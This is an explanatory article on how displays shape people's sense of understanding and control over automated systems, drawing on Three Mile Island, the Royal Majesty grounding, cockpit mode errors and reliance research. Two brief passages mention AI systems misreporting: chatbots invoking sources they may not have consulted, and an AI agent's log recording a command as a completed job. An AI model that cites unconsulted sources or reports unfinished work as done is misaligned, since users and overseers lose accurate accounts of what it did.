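# How interface presentation affects users' sense of understanding and control over automated systems

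## What an interface shows and what the system does

An automated system does work that a person would otherwise do, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, deciding when a boiler fires, picking the posts that someone reads or drafting an answer to a question. Most users never see inside the system. They know it through its interface, which takes their commands through buttons, dials, settings or typed text and has a display, meaning everything the interface presents to the user, including lights, text, pictures and sounds. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and human-computer interaction examine how well people can understand and control a system through its interface. They have long worried that a display can look complete when it isn't, so that people feel they understand and control the system when they do not.

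Behind the display, a system has a state and a decision logic. The state is the system's actual condition at a given moment, such as the water temperature or the position of a valve, whether or not the interface shows it. The decision logic is the set of rules, or the computation learned from data, that determines what the system does next. Many systems also have modes, which are settings that change how the system responds to the same input. For example, a camera's shutter button takes a photograph in one mode and starts recording video in another.

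### One screen, several states

A display assigns a screen to every state the system can be in. There are nearly always far more states than screens, so different states share the same screen. A user who looks at a screen therefore cannot tell exactly which state the system is in, and can only narrow it down to the group of states that produce that screen.

Take an invented heating app with one large word at the top.

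| Actual state | Burner now | House in an hour | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burner is running and the schedule has hours to go | Alight | Warm | "On" |
| The boiler has locked out: a safety control has stopped the burner until someone resets it | Out | Cold | "On" |
| The burner is running, but the schedule will switch it off in two minutes | Alight | Cooling | "On" |

Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose she is on a train and wonders whether she forgot to turn the heating on. "On" is a good answer, because the answer is the same in all three rows. If she wants to know whether the burner is alight, "On" is misleading in the row where the boiler is locked out. If she wants to know whether the house will be warm when she gets home, "On" is close to useless. A display is good enough for a question when any two states with the same screen also have the same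 answer. In symbols, if q(s) is the answer in state s, then q(s) = q(s′) whenever d(s) = d(s′).

*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) presents a method for checking cockpit displays that is based on much the same idea. Its example is a machine with five states, in which the user triggers an event in state 1. If a condition C1 is true, the machine passes through state 2 to state 5. If C1 is false, it passes through state 3 and then reaches state 5 either directly or through state 4. A user who only has to get the machine to state 5 needs no information. A user who has to get there through state 3 must know beforehand whether C1 is true, so a display without C1 is inadequate for that user, even though the machine is the same. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which the display shows C1 correctly but doesn't help because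 the user has never learned that C1 affects the route.

That last case concerns decision logic, so showing more of the system's state would not solve it. The heating app could show the water temperature, the flame and the room temperature, and its owner still might not know what the boiler will do at six o'clock. The problem gets worse when nobody wrote the rules down, as when a neural network runs the heating. Schrills and Franke (2026) note in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* that users may then lose track of when and how the heater turns on or off. They regard this as an old problem with automation that the network's opacity intensifies.

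When a system's state varies continuously, as a car's speed and position do, it is possible to count how much of that state a user can recover from the interface. *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) treats interface design as a choice of which sensors to show. Users can also estimate how fast a reading is changing by watching it, as when they infer speed from position, so they can recover somewhat more than the screen displays. The paper's "user information index" is the number of dimensions of the state that a user can reconstruct and predict in this way. The remaining dimensions are unobservable from that interface. The paper compares two interfaces for the task of keeping one quantity above a minimum. One lets users follow the task and suits them at every level of trust. The other does not, so users have to rely on trust in place of the missing information,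 and the interface meets the paper's requirement only for those whose trust is already high.

### Omissions with and without a mark

Every display leaves things out, and a good one leaves out a great deal on purpose. A homeowner who had to read every sensor in the boiler would soon stop opening the app, and Degani and colleagues look for a display that is succinct as well as correct for the task. Omissions become a problem when nothing on the screen marks them. "On (flame not measured)" contains no more information about the burner than "On" does, but it gives the user a reason to check whether the radiator is warm. A user who sees only "On" is likely to assume that the most ordinary of the three states is the actual one.

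A chatbot can mention a source in an ordinary sentence without showing whether it consulted one. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can produce that sentence after retrieving the notice or when no such notice exists. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 chatbot answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation to which the user replied. Of these answers, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written web address. Counting other links and source panels would add little, since 91.6% of the answers with anything to inspect contained a web address. The figures come from exported conversations, which may have lost some sources that users saw on screen, so the real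 difference could be smaller, though a great many sources would have to be missing to eliminate it.

### Felt and tested understanding

Felt understanding is how well users say they understand a system, usually measured with a rating question such as "How well do you understand how this works, from 1 to 7?" Tested understanding is how well the same users do on a test, such as predicting what the system will do in a given situation or explaining how it works. The two can differ even for simple devices. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's overestimate of how well they could explain how something works.

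A display limits how well anyone can score on some of these tests. Suppose the boiler has locked out on one in ten of the occasions when the app shows "On". A heating engineer who sees only the screen and is asked whether the burner is alight can do no better than answer "yes" every time and be wrong one time in ten. The display does not limit the rating in this way, so the owner can still give herself a 7.

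The gap is the user's rating of her understanding minus her test score, with both on a common scale. For example, a user might rate her understanding at 6 out of 7 and then predict the system correctly in 11 of 20 cases. Rescaling the rating so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1 gives (6 − 1) / 6, or 0.83. Her test score is 11/20, or 0.55, so the gap is 0.28.

That number needs careful interpretation. If each question had only two possible answers, guessing alone would score about 0.5, and correcting for guessing would lower 0.55 to 0.10 and widen the gap to 0.73. A user who circles 6 also doesn't mean that she would get 83% of the questions right. Researchers can partly address these problems by asking users to predict their own test score, which puts both numbers in the same unit. They can also compare two displays of the same system using the same questions. If the gap grows when the display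 changes, the mismatch between the scales can't easily explain the growth, because it is roughly the same for both displays. Such a comparison is much stronger evidence than a single gap from a single group.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Four of them asked users to rate their understanding of the advice. Raees and Papangelis warn that such self-assessments do not necessarily help measure what users do with the advice.

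### Felt and actual control

Felt control is how far users say they determine what the system does, and it is also measured with a rating. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) uses the related term "agency" for a user's certainty that their own action caused an outcome. It gives the example of auto-aim in some shooting games. If the auto-aim is too generous, players may stop believing that they hit the target through skill. Felt control can therefore fall as a machine takes over more of the work, but the chapter adds that it need not fall if users know what is going on and can act at any point.

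Actual control is how far users' actions change what the system does. Measuring it requires varying the input, keeping everything else as equal as possible, and checking whether the outcome varies too, which a questionnaire cannot do. The owner of the heating app could toss a coin each evening for twenty evenings, turning the dial up on heads and leaving it alone on tails. If the living room is warm on nine of ten evenings with the dial up and on six of ten without, the dial raises the chance of a warm room by 0.3. If she believes it raises the chance by 0.8, her felt control exceeds her actual control by 0.5. While the boiler is locked out, the dial has no effect on the heating, but the number beside it on the screen still goes up when she turns it, and this sort of feedback could sustain her feeling of control.

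### Trust and reliance

People who cannot see everything a system does still have to decide how far to rely on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output or leaving it unchecked. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances get in the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Because trust and reliance can differ in these ways, a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

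Calibration is the match between a user's trust or confidence in a system and how often the system is right. Someone who expects an 80% accurate system to be right 95% of the time is badly calibrated, and Lee and See call this excess trust "overtrust".

A researcher can measure reliance by sorting a user's decisions into a two-by-two table. The counts here are invented and cover 100 yes-or-no questions on which a system gave advice.

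| | System's output right | System's output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| User rejects | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output or leaving it unchecked. Its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepted, here 14 / 20, or 70%. Underreliance means rejecting a right output, and its rate is 8 / 80, or 10%. The choice of denominator matters because the same 14 mistakes are only 14% of all decisions. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem either. This user gets the right answer 78 times, two fewer than if she had accepted everything, even though she accepted most of the system's errors. Overreliance is harder to observe in a more accurate system. If only two outputs in a hundred were wrong, a researcher would have only two chances to see it.

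Raees and Papangelis, as well as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out a weakness in the table, which is that a user may agree with the advice by coincidence. She might have given some of those 14 wrong answers without any advice. In most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review (20 of 22), people therefore answered first, saw the advice, then answered again. Suppose that on 9 of the 14 the user had already chosen the same wrong answer, and that on the other 5 she started with the right one and gave it up. Suppose she also started with the right answer on the 6 wrong outputs that she rejected. Her relative self-reliance, using the formula in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the number of times she kept a right answer against wrong advice, divided by the number of times she started with a right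 answer and got wrong advice: 6 / (6 + 5), or 55%. A companion measure, relative AI reliance, is how often she switches when she starts out wrong and the advice is right, as a share of all such cases.

These measures are better than the plain table at separating the influence of the advice from mere overlap, but they also change the situation they measure. People rarely write down a guess about the boiler before opening a heating app, and someone who has just committed to an answer may examine the advice more closely than someone who has not. The plain table still better describes how many errors get through in use.

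Both methods are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a long answer can be partly right, that a user may accept one sentence and reject the next, and that the influence builds up over many exchanges with no single moment of acceptance. Advice about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer to compare it with. For open-ended tasks, they suggest measuring how much of the system's text remains in the user's final version, or whether the user eventually got what they wanted, though both measures are harder to interpret than a score of 14 out of 20.

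Complacency and automation bias are two further terms for how people let errors through. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than is warranted by how often it fails and how serious its failures are. Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so missing faults or following wrong advice. Researchers typically studied the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) proposed a single explanation for both, based on attention. In the house with the locked-out boiler, a complacent owner has not looked at the heating for weeks, while an owner with automation bias stands in a cold kitchen, reads "On", and does not check whether the radiator is warm.

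## Indicators that report a command or an assumption instead of a measurement

A heating app can show "On" when the burner isn't lit because it displays the schedule's call for heat without checking for a flame. Designers have an incentive to build indicators this way. The command already exists as an electrical signal or a value in software, whereas checking its result requires a sensor, wiring and maintenance.

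### The chain from command to display

In most control systems, a command goes to an actuator, a part such as a motor or an electromagnet that turns signals into movement. The actuator changes a physical condition, a sensor measures that condition, and a display shows the measurement. An indicator can take its signal from any point along this chain, but it cannot reveal a fault beyond that point. The table shows how this works for a relief valve, which opens to let steam out when pressure is too high and should then close.

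| Where the indicator takes its signal | What "closed" establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The controller has called for the valve to close | The actuator has not moved |
| Actuator | The actuator has moved to its closing position | The valve has jammed |
| Valve position | The valve has moved to its closed position | A worn seal lets steam past |
| Pipe beyond the valve | Little or no steam is getting through | The sensor in the pipe is faulty |

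Signals from further along the chain from command to physical effect cover more faults, but they can be slower and harder to interpret. A pipe stays hot for some time after the valve closes, and a small leak can keep it hot for weeks. Showing the command beside the valve's position is also useful, because a disagreement between them points to a stuck valve. A display becomes misleading when it shows only the command and labels it "closed". The label "close signal sent" would at least make clear that the indicator doesn't report the valve's position. Software can cause the same confusion, as when an AI agent's log records a command as a finished job.

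### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power up to that time. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated it for six months. Shortly after 4:00 a.m., the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. At 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

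The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until operators shut a backup valve, the block valve, at 6:22 a.m. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its capacity, through the relief valve and a separate drainage line. At one point, as much as two-thirds of the reactor core may have been above the water.

The President's Commission found that the relief valve's indicator light in the Three Mile Island control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. When the electric power that opened the valve went off, the operators wrongly took the light to mean that the valve had shut. The plant had added the light because the valve had stuck open undetected about a year earlier, but the light could not show whether the valve was stuck.

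Another example came the same morning, at a different point in the chain. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but closed valves on both supply lines kept the water from reaching the generators. This time, lights in the control room correctly showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

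### How much evidence the light provided

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put a number on what the relief valve light was worth. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability that the light reads "closed" if the valve is stuck open, divided by the probability that it reads "closed" if the valve has closed. Suppose, for illustration, that such a valve sticks open once in every 50 times it opens, so the odds that it is stuck are 1 to 49. A light that follows the command reads "closed" in both cases, so the ratio is 1/1 and the odds do not change. A position sensor that gave the right reading 99% of the time, whichever position the valve was in, would have a ratio of 1/99, so a "closed" reading would lower the odds that the valve is stuck.

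| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the valve is stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Command light reads "closed" | 1 | 2% |
| Position sensor reads "closed" | 1/99 | 0.02% |
| Position sensor reads "open" | 99 | 67% |

A command light provides some evidence about faults earlier in the chain, but none about whether a valve that received the signal then stuck. If one failure in ten happened because the controller never sent the signal, the light would reveal those failures, the ratio would be 0.9, and a reading of "closed" would lower the chance of an open valve from 2% to 1.8%.

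An operator who understood that the light did not measure the valve's position would ignore it and look elsewhere. In an example with invented numbers, mistaking the light for a position sensor lowers the operator's odds that the valve is open from 1:49 to 1:4,851. Later signs of a leak then need a combined likelihood ratio of 4,851, instead of 49, to bring the odds to even. This fits the President's Commission's finding that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other indications.

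### The readings that pointed to a leak

The crew had plenty of other indications that the relief valve was open. Steam escaping through it passed down a drain pipe with a temperature sensor, and under one of the plant's emergency procedures, 200°F indicated an open valve. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230°F that morning, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. The crew discounted the readings because a slight leak in the relief valve or another valve usually kept the pipe hot. Zewe had seen readings near 200°F before. He also reasoned that the pipe would need time to cool because the relief valve had just opened.

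The leak had made a hot pipe weak evidence of a stuck valve. Suppose the pipe is hot 95% of the time when the valve is stuck. If it is hot only 5% of the time when the valve is properly closed, the likelihood ratio is 19, and a hot pipe raises the chance of a stuck valve from 2% to 28%. If a leak and leftover heat make the pipe hot 60% of the time with the valve closed, the ratio is about 1.6 and the chance rises only to 3%. Another procedure required operators to shut the block valve when the pipe passed 130°F, but the pipe had been well above that for weeks and the block valve was still open. Even so, Zewe's explanation should have become less convincing as the morning went on, because leftover heat fades. At 285°F, the pipe was also much hotter than the crew was used to.

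The pressurizer's water-level gauge misled the operators most, even though it was accurate. They treated its level as a measure of how much water the whole cooling system contained. With the relief valve stuck open, the level rose while the pressure fell. Later, water in the reactor began turning to steam, which pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed that the pressurizer was full while the system was losing water. The operators had been trained to rely on the level in this way and to keep the system from filling completely. They therefore cut the emergency water injection, which had started automatically, from about 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100.

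No instrument corrected the mistake. The panel showed pressure and temperature separately, and nothing on it indicated that the two together meant the water was boiling. Some important indicators were on the back of the panel. At 4:11 a.m., an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the structure around the reactor. Temperature and pressure in the building also rose, and soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam along with water. By then more than 100 alarms had gone off, and the printer that listed them was running more than an hour late. One operator, Craig Faust, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

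### How far the display caused the accident

The President's Commission concluded that the reactor core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if operators had not cut the emergency injection. They could therefore have prevented the damage without knowing about the valve, which makes the light one cause among several. The Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor and listed deficient training first among its contributors, followed by confusing procedures and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. The control room comes fourth in the Commission's overview, as a further example of inattention to the people running the plant. The commissioners still agreed unanimously that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage.

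An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 supports the emphasis on training. A relief valve stuck open there too, and according to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the operators had no direct indication of it and assumed that it had closed. They also interfered with the emergency injection. However, they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident had no serious consequences. The plant was running at only 9% power, which left far less heat to remove, so the better outcome is little evidence that its crew was more capable than the one at Three Mile Island. But the incident does show that other operators had already made the same mistake. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an operator who was at Davis-Besse during the incident recalls wondering why the Three Mile Island crew didn't know about the problem. The article's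 explanation, as its title states, is that the crew did what they had been trained to do.

At the Beznau plant in Switzerland, by contrast, operators recognised a stuck relief valve in about three minutes because a mechanical indicator in the control room showed the valve's position, according to a reader's comment on Devanney's site that cites another official inquiry into Three Mile Island. A comment is weak evidence, and three incidents at three plants cannot separate the effect of displays from that of training. But the explanation is plausible, since operators can read the valve's position directly from such an indicator instead of inferring it from pressure, level and heat.

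Training and display are also hard to separate, because better training would have compensated for the display by teaching the crew what the light was connected to and what a rising pressurizer level could mean. Operators would have to apply that training correctly every time, even at four in the morning amid 100 alarms, for as long as the misleading indicator stayed on the panel.

### The estimated track of the Royal Majesty

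While the light at Three Mile Island showed a command, the bridge of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed a position calculated on the assumption that nothing was pushing the ship sideways. The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995. At 10:25 p.m. the next day it ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

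About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. Satellite data returned briefly, then stopped for good at about 1:11 p.m. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning works well over short periods, but the error from wind and current grows over time. An east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship towards the shoals. The ship drifted 17 miles in roughly 33.5 hours, an average of about half a knot, which nobody on the bridge would have felt on a ship making 14 knots or more.

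The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm. From then on it displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", its code for having no valid satellite position. These letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, on a screen roughly three inches high, and the receiver stood on a chart table behind the main console. The installer could have wired the receiver to a loud external alarm but did not.

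Nothing changed at the console where the officers spent most of their watch. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check that mark because its manufacturer expected a receiver without satellites to send blanks. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the radar screen kept showing the ship on its planned track. The main display did not show this change of mode, a problem that also leads to errors in cockpits.

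### Checks that shared the same error

As a safeguard against bad positions, an alarm on the bridge sounded if the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and the same speed measurement, so they agreed almost exactly and would have done so wherever the wind took the ship.

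The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they copied the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the screen. The silent alarm and the matching chart gave almost no evidence, even together, that the ship was on course, because both would have looked the same if it were miles away. An officer who mistakes them for independent checks will grow more confident with each one.

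The crew had some reason to rely on the alarm. In earlier months, when the ship's own structure blocked the satellite signal, the estimated position had jumped around on the map and usually set off the alarm. Nothing the officers had seen prepared them for a complete and lasting loss of signal, which produced a smooth track and no alarm.

A Loran-C receiver, which used land-based radio stations, stood near the GPS unit and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The navigator expected the two receivers to agree within a mile, even near Bermuda. At the average rate of drift, the difference would have passed a mile after about two hours. The autopilot could not compare the two positions, and the NTSB concluded that an autopilot that compared them and sounded an alarm when they disagreed might have prevented the accident. The officers could also have compared them. The chief officer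 testified that he did so at 5:00 and 6:00 p.m. on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. Steady drift would have put the ship about 14 miles off by then. The NTSB found that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

### The officers' share of the blame

The NTSB's statement of probable cause names the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It does not estimate how much each contributed. The cruise line had not bought the autopilot manufacturer's classroom training, and the second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero metres, a setting meant for harbours. At its usual setting of three metres, the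 alarm might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Elsewhere in its report, though, the NTSB attributes much of the grounding to the interface. It found that a connected external alarm, or one that kept sounding until someone silenced it, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. It also judged that the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had been properly fitted to the people using it.

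Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, think even this blames the crew too much. They distinguish data that were available from data that officers could observe in practice. "DR" was on the screen for the whole voyage, but officers went to the chart table to copy a position, and they saw one and copied it. Lützhöft and Dekker also ask why anyone would install a warning system if it is a mistake to rely on it.

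Their argument is strong for the first day, when the ship was in open water and every instrument the officers normally used agreed. It also applies to part of the final evening. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo just where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by sight. The echo's position and timing gave him good reason to think he had found the right buoy, but he was unlucky.

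It is less convincing for the last two hours. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy may have meant much the same as reporting that the ship had passed its charted position. But the master had asked because a sighting would have been a check on the charted position. Lookouts also reported a yellow light, then high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. None of those reports came through the GPS receiver, and the second officer acknowledged each one without acting on it.

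## Modes and rules that the display does not make clear

When the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver lost its satellite signal, it switched to another mode, and the officers kept reading its positions as before. Researchers call an action a "mode error" when it suits one mode of a device but the device is in another.

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a universal remote control with buttons for choosing the television, stereo, VCR or cable box. A user presses "VCR", starts a film, and then rushes to mute the sound when the phone rings. The mute button does nothing because it works only in television mode, and the remote is still in VCR mode. The buttons do not stay down and the remote has no screen, so the user has to remember which device she chose last.

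### Modes that change without a command

The remote's mode at least depends only on what its user has done. The current mode and the user's command determine the next mode, so a user who knows the rule for changing modes and remembers her commands can always work out the mode. Many automated systems also change mode in response to conditions such as speed or altitude. These changes can happen without any command, so a user who remembers all her commands can still be wrong about the mode. To keep track of it, she must also know which conditions cause a change and notice when they occur, or else look at the mode display at the right moment.

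An airliner's flight management system can steer the aircraft for nearly the whole flight. Pilots can type an entire route into a keyboard unit, or dial a single altitude, speed or heading into a control panel. Abbreviations on the main flight display show the active modes. Some mode changes follow a pilot's command, but others happen when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or approaches an unsafe speed. For example, if a pilot selects too fast a climb in the "vertical speed" mode, the airspeed drops and the system switches to another mode to keep the airspeed safe. The rate of climb can then change sharply without any new input from the pilots.

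Automatic changes can also alter the effect of a pilot's next command. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how this contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. In the A320's "open descent" mode, the engines idle, the aircraft maintains its speed by descending, and the system ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. Pilots can select this mode by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob. Near a target altitude, however, the aircraft automatically switches to a mode for levelling off, and choosing a lower altitude then starts an open descent even if the pilot does not pull the knob. Sarter and Woods conclude that the pilot chose a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. He would have expected no mode change and had little reason to look for one. The crew discovered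 the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

An "automation surprise" occurs when an automatic system does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found the potential for such surprises greatest when the system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their knowledge of how it works, and the display gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Flight crews generally discovered their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display, for example when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend. Woods and Sarter's list of pilots' questions about these incidents, which extends one by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, includes "What is it doing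 now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

### Pilots' reports of surprises

To find out what prompted such questions, Sarter and Woods sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Because only 15% responded, these percentages may not represent the airline's other pilots. The incidents the pilots described are more informative.

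In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but left 31,000 in the keyboard unit as their cruising altitude. At the point where the display showed the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level, even though the pilots had engaged the autopilot and the mode for following the programmed descent. While they worked out why, the aircraft slowed from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the system took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which caused an alert at air traffic control.

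In other reports, the same information could differ between pages of the keyboard unit. Pilots who entered a lower speed on the cruise page expected the descent page to change too. It did not, and the aircraft sped up when it began to descend. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded.

The 25 pilots who wrote that they could not follow the calculations behind the programmed descent had a somewhat different problem. The system works out a path from altitude, speed and distance, and they could not picture that path well enough to predict what the aircraft would do to stay on it. Knowing the name of the active mode would not have helped them predict this, because they did not understand how the system makes decisions. A correct mode label can easily hide that gap in their knowledge.

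Sarter and Woods also watched 10 crews learn to fly the 737-300 in 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, but most of their later errors and questions concerned how the parts of the system worked together. For example, a pilot could describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal takeoff but struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted takeoff, a problem educational researchers call "inert knowledge".

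### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods built a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the likely problems they had identified from the surveys and training sessions. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, each taking about an hour. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, with an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. Some problems, such as a failed radio signal, occurred in the simulator, while others were questions about what the pilot would do or expected to see.

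Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations and on questions about the system's behaviour.

| Task | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 of 20 disconnected it without prompting |
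| Predict the throttle mode labels during takeoff | Two labels appear in turn | 5 of 20 named both |
| Say when the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | It becomes available below 2,000 feet | 5 of 20 recalled the altitude |
| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the signals to the runway | Three methods work | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 14 suggested at least one that would not work |

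Some of these results are more worrying than others. A pilot can land safely without remembering the figure of 2,000 feet, and knowing one way out of the approach mode may be enough. But a pilot who tries a method that does not work loses time, and Sarter and Woods set this task because an air traffic controller may tell a crew to turn at once to avoid a collision. Six of the pilots thought pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode, which was a reasonable guess because many everyday devices work that way.

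The loss of the glideslope tested whether pilots noticed a change as well as whether they understood it. The glideslope is the radio signal that guides an aircraft's descent to the runway. When it failed at about 3,000 feet, its pointer and the steering bars disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, even though they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

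Experience helped with some tasks. None of the six trainees could say what happens when a pilot selects too fast a climb in vertical speed mode, but nine of the 14 experienced pilots could. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot, at least once, to activate a mode that would pursue a new target they had entered. Most of these omissions involved targets typed into the keyboard, possibly because the keyboard unit and the buttons that activate its modes are in different places.

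Sarter and Woods suspected that the pilots thought they understood more than they did, because the simulator revealed more serious problems than the surveys had led them to expect. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, since the surveys covered different pilots and the simulated flight deliberately focused on known difficulties. Comments after the flight are more direct evidence; one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work around gaps in their knowledge for years by using a few familiar modes, and the situations that would expose those gaps are rare.

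### Explaining a surprise after the fact

Pilots might do badly in a simulator simply because they are busy. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe removed the time pressure by asking airline pilots to explain surprises described in a questionnaire. They analysed 178 questionnaires, each with three of five scenarios.

| Scenario | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
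|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft overshoots the radio signal that marks the line of the runway | 83% |
| The aircraft is levelling off when the pilot selects a new, lower altitude, and it keeps climbing | 49% |
| The pilot selects a turn just after takeoff, and the aircraft flies straight on | 48% |
| The pilot correctly enters a change of runway, and the aircraft keeps its old heading | 29% |
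| The pilot correctly programs a descent, and the aircraft misses the altitude limits along it | 21% |

Mauro and colleagues argue that pilots did best on the overshoot scenario because someone flying by hand can make the same mistake by turning too late. The two scenarios of intermediate difficulty depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flying. For instance, the automation may wait until a certain altitude after takeoff before turning, and in most aircraft the display does not show that altitude. The hardest scenarios depend on how the flight computer stores and uses data that pilots mostly cannot see. Changing the runway can leave a gap in the stored route, and the computer may then keep the aircraft on the last valid heading.

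The captains in the study had flown nearly 11,000 hours on average, but neither rank nor hours predicted pilots' scores. Fewer than 5% of the pilots said they knew little or very little about aircraft automation. The scores may underestimate what pilots knew about their own aircraft, because the scenarios did not name an aircraft type and some may not have applied to the one they flew. Even so, the results suggest that long experience with a system is not enough to teach pilots its rules. When the data behind a surprise are hidden, the pilot may never find out what caused it.

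### A formal check for ambiguous displays

Researchers can also look for this kind of problem without testing users. Degani, Heymann and colleagues check cockpit displays with a five-step method that compares a machine's behavior with what a well-informed user could predict from its display.

1. Write the machine as a list of states and transitions, including the transitions that happen automatically.
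2. Decide which differences between states matter for the user's task. For a cruise control, the driver needs to know whether she or the car is controlling the speed.
3. Write a second, usually smaller machine, the user's model. Its states are the situations that the user can tell apart from the display, and its transitions are the ones in the manual or training.
4. Start both machines together and apply the same events to each, recording every pair of machine state and user-model state that can occur.
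5. Examine each pair for a difference between the user's prediction and what the machine does.

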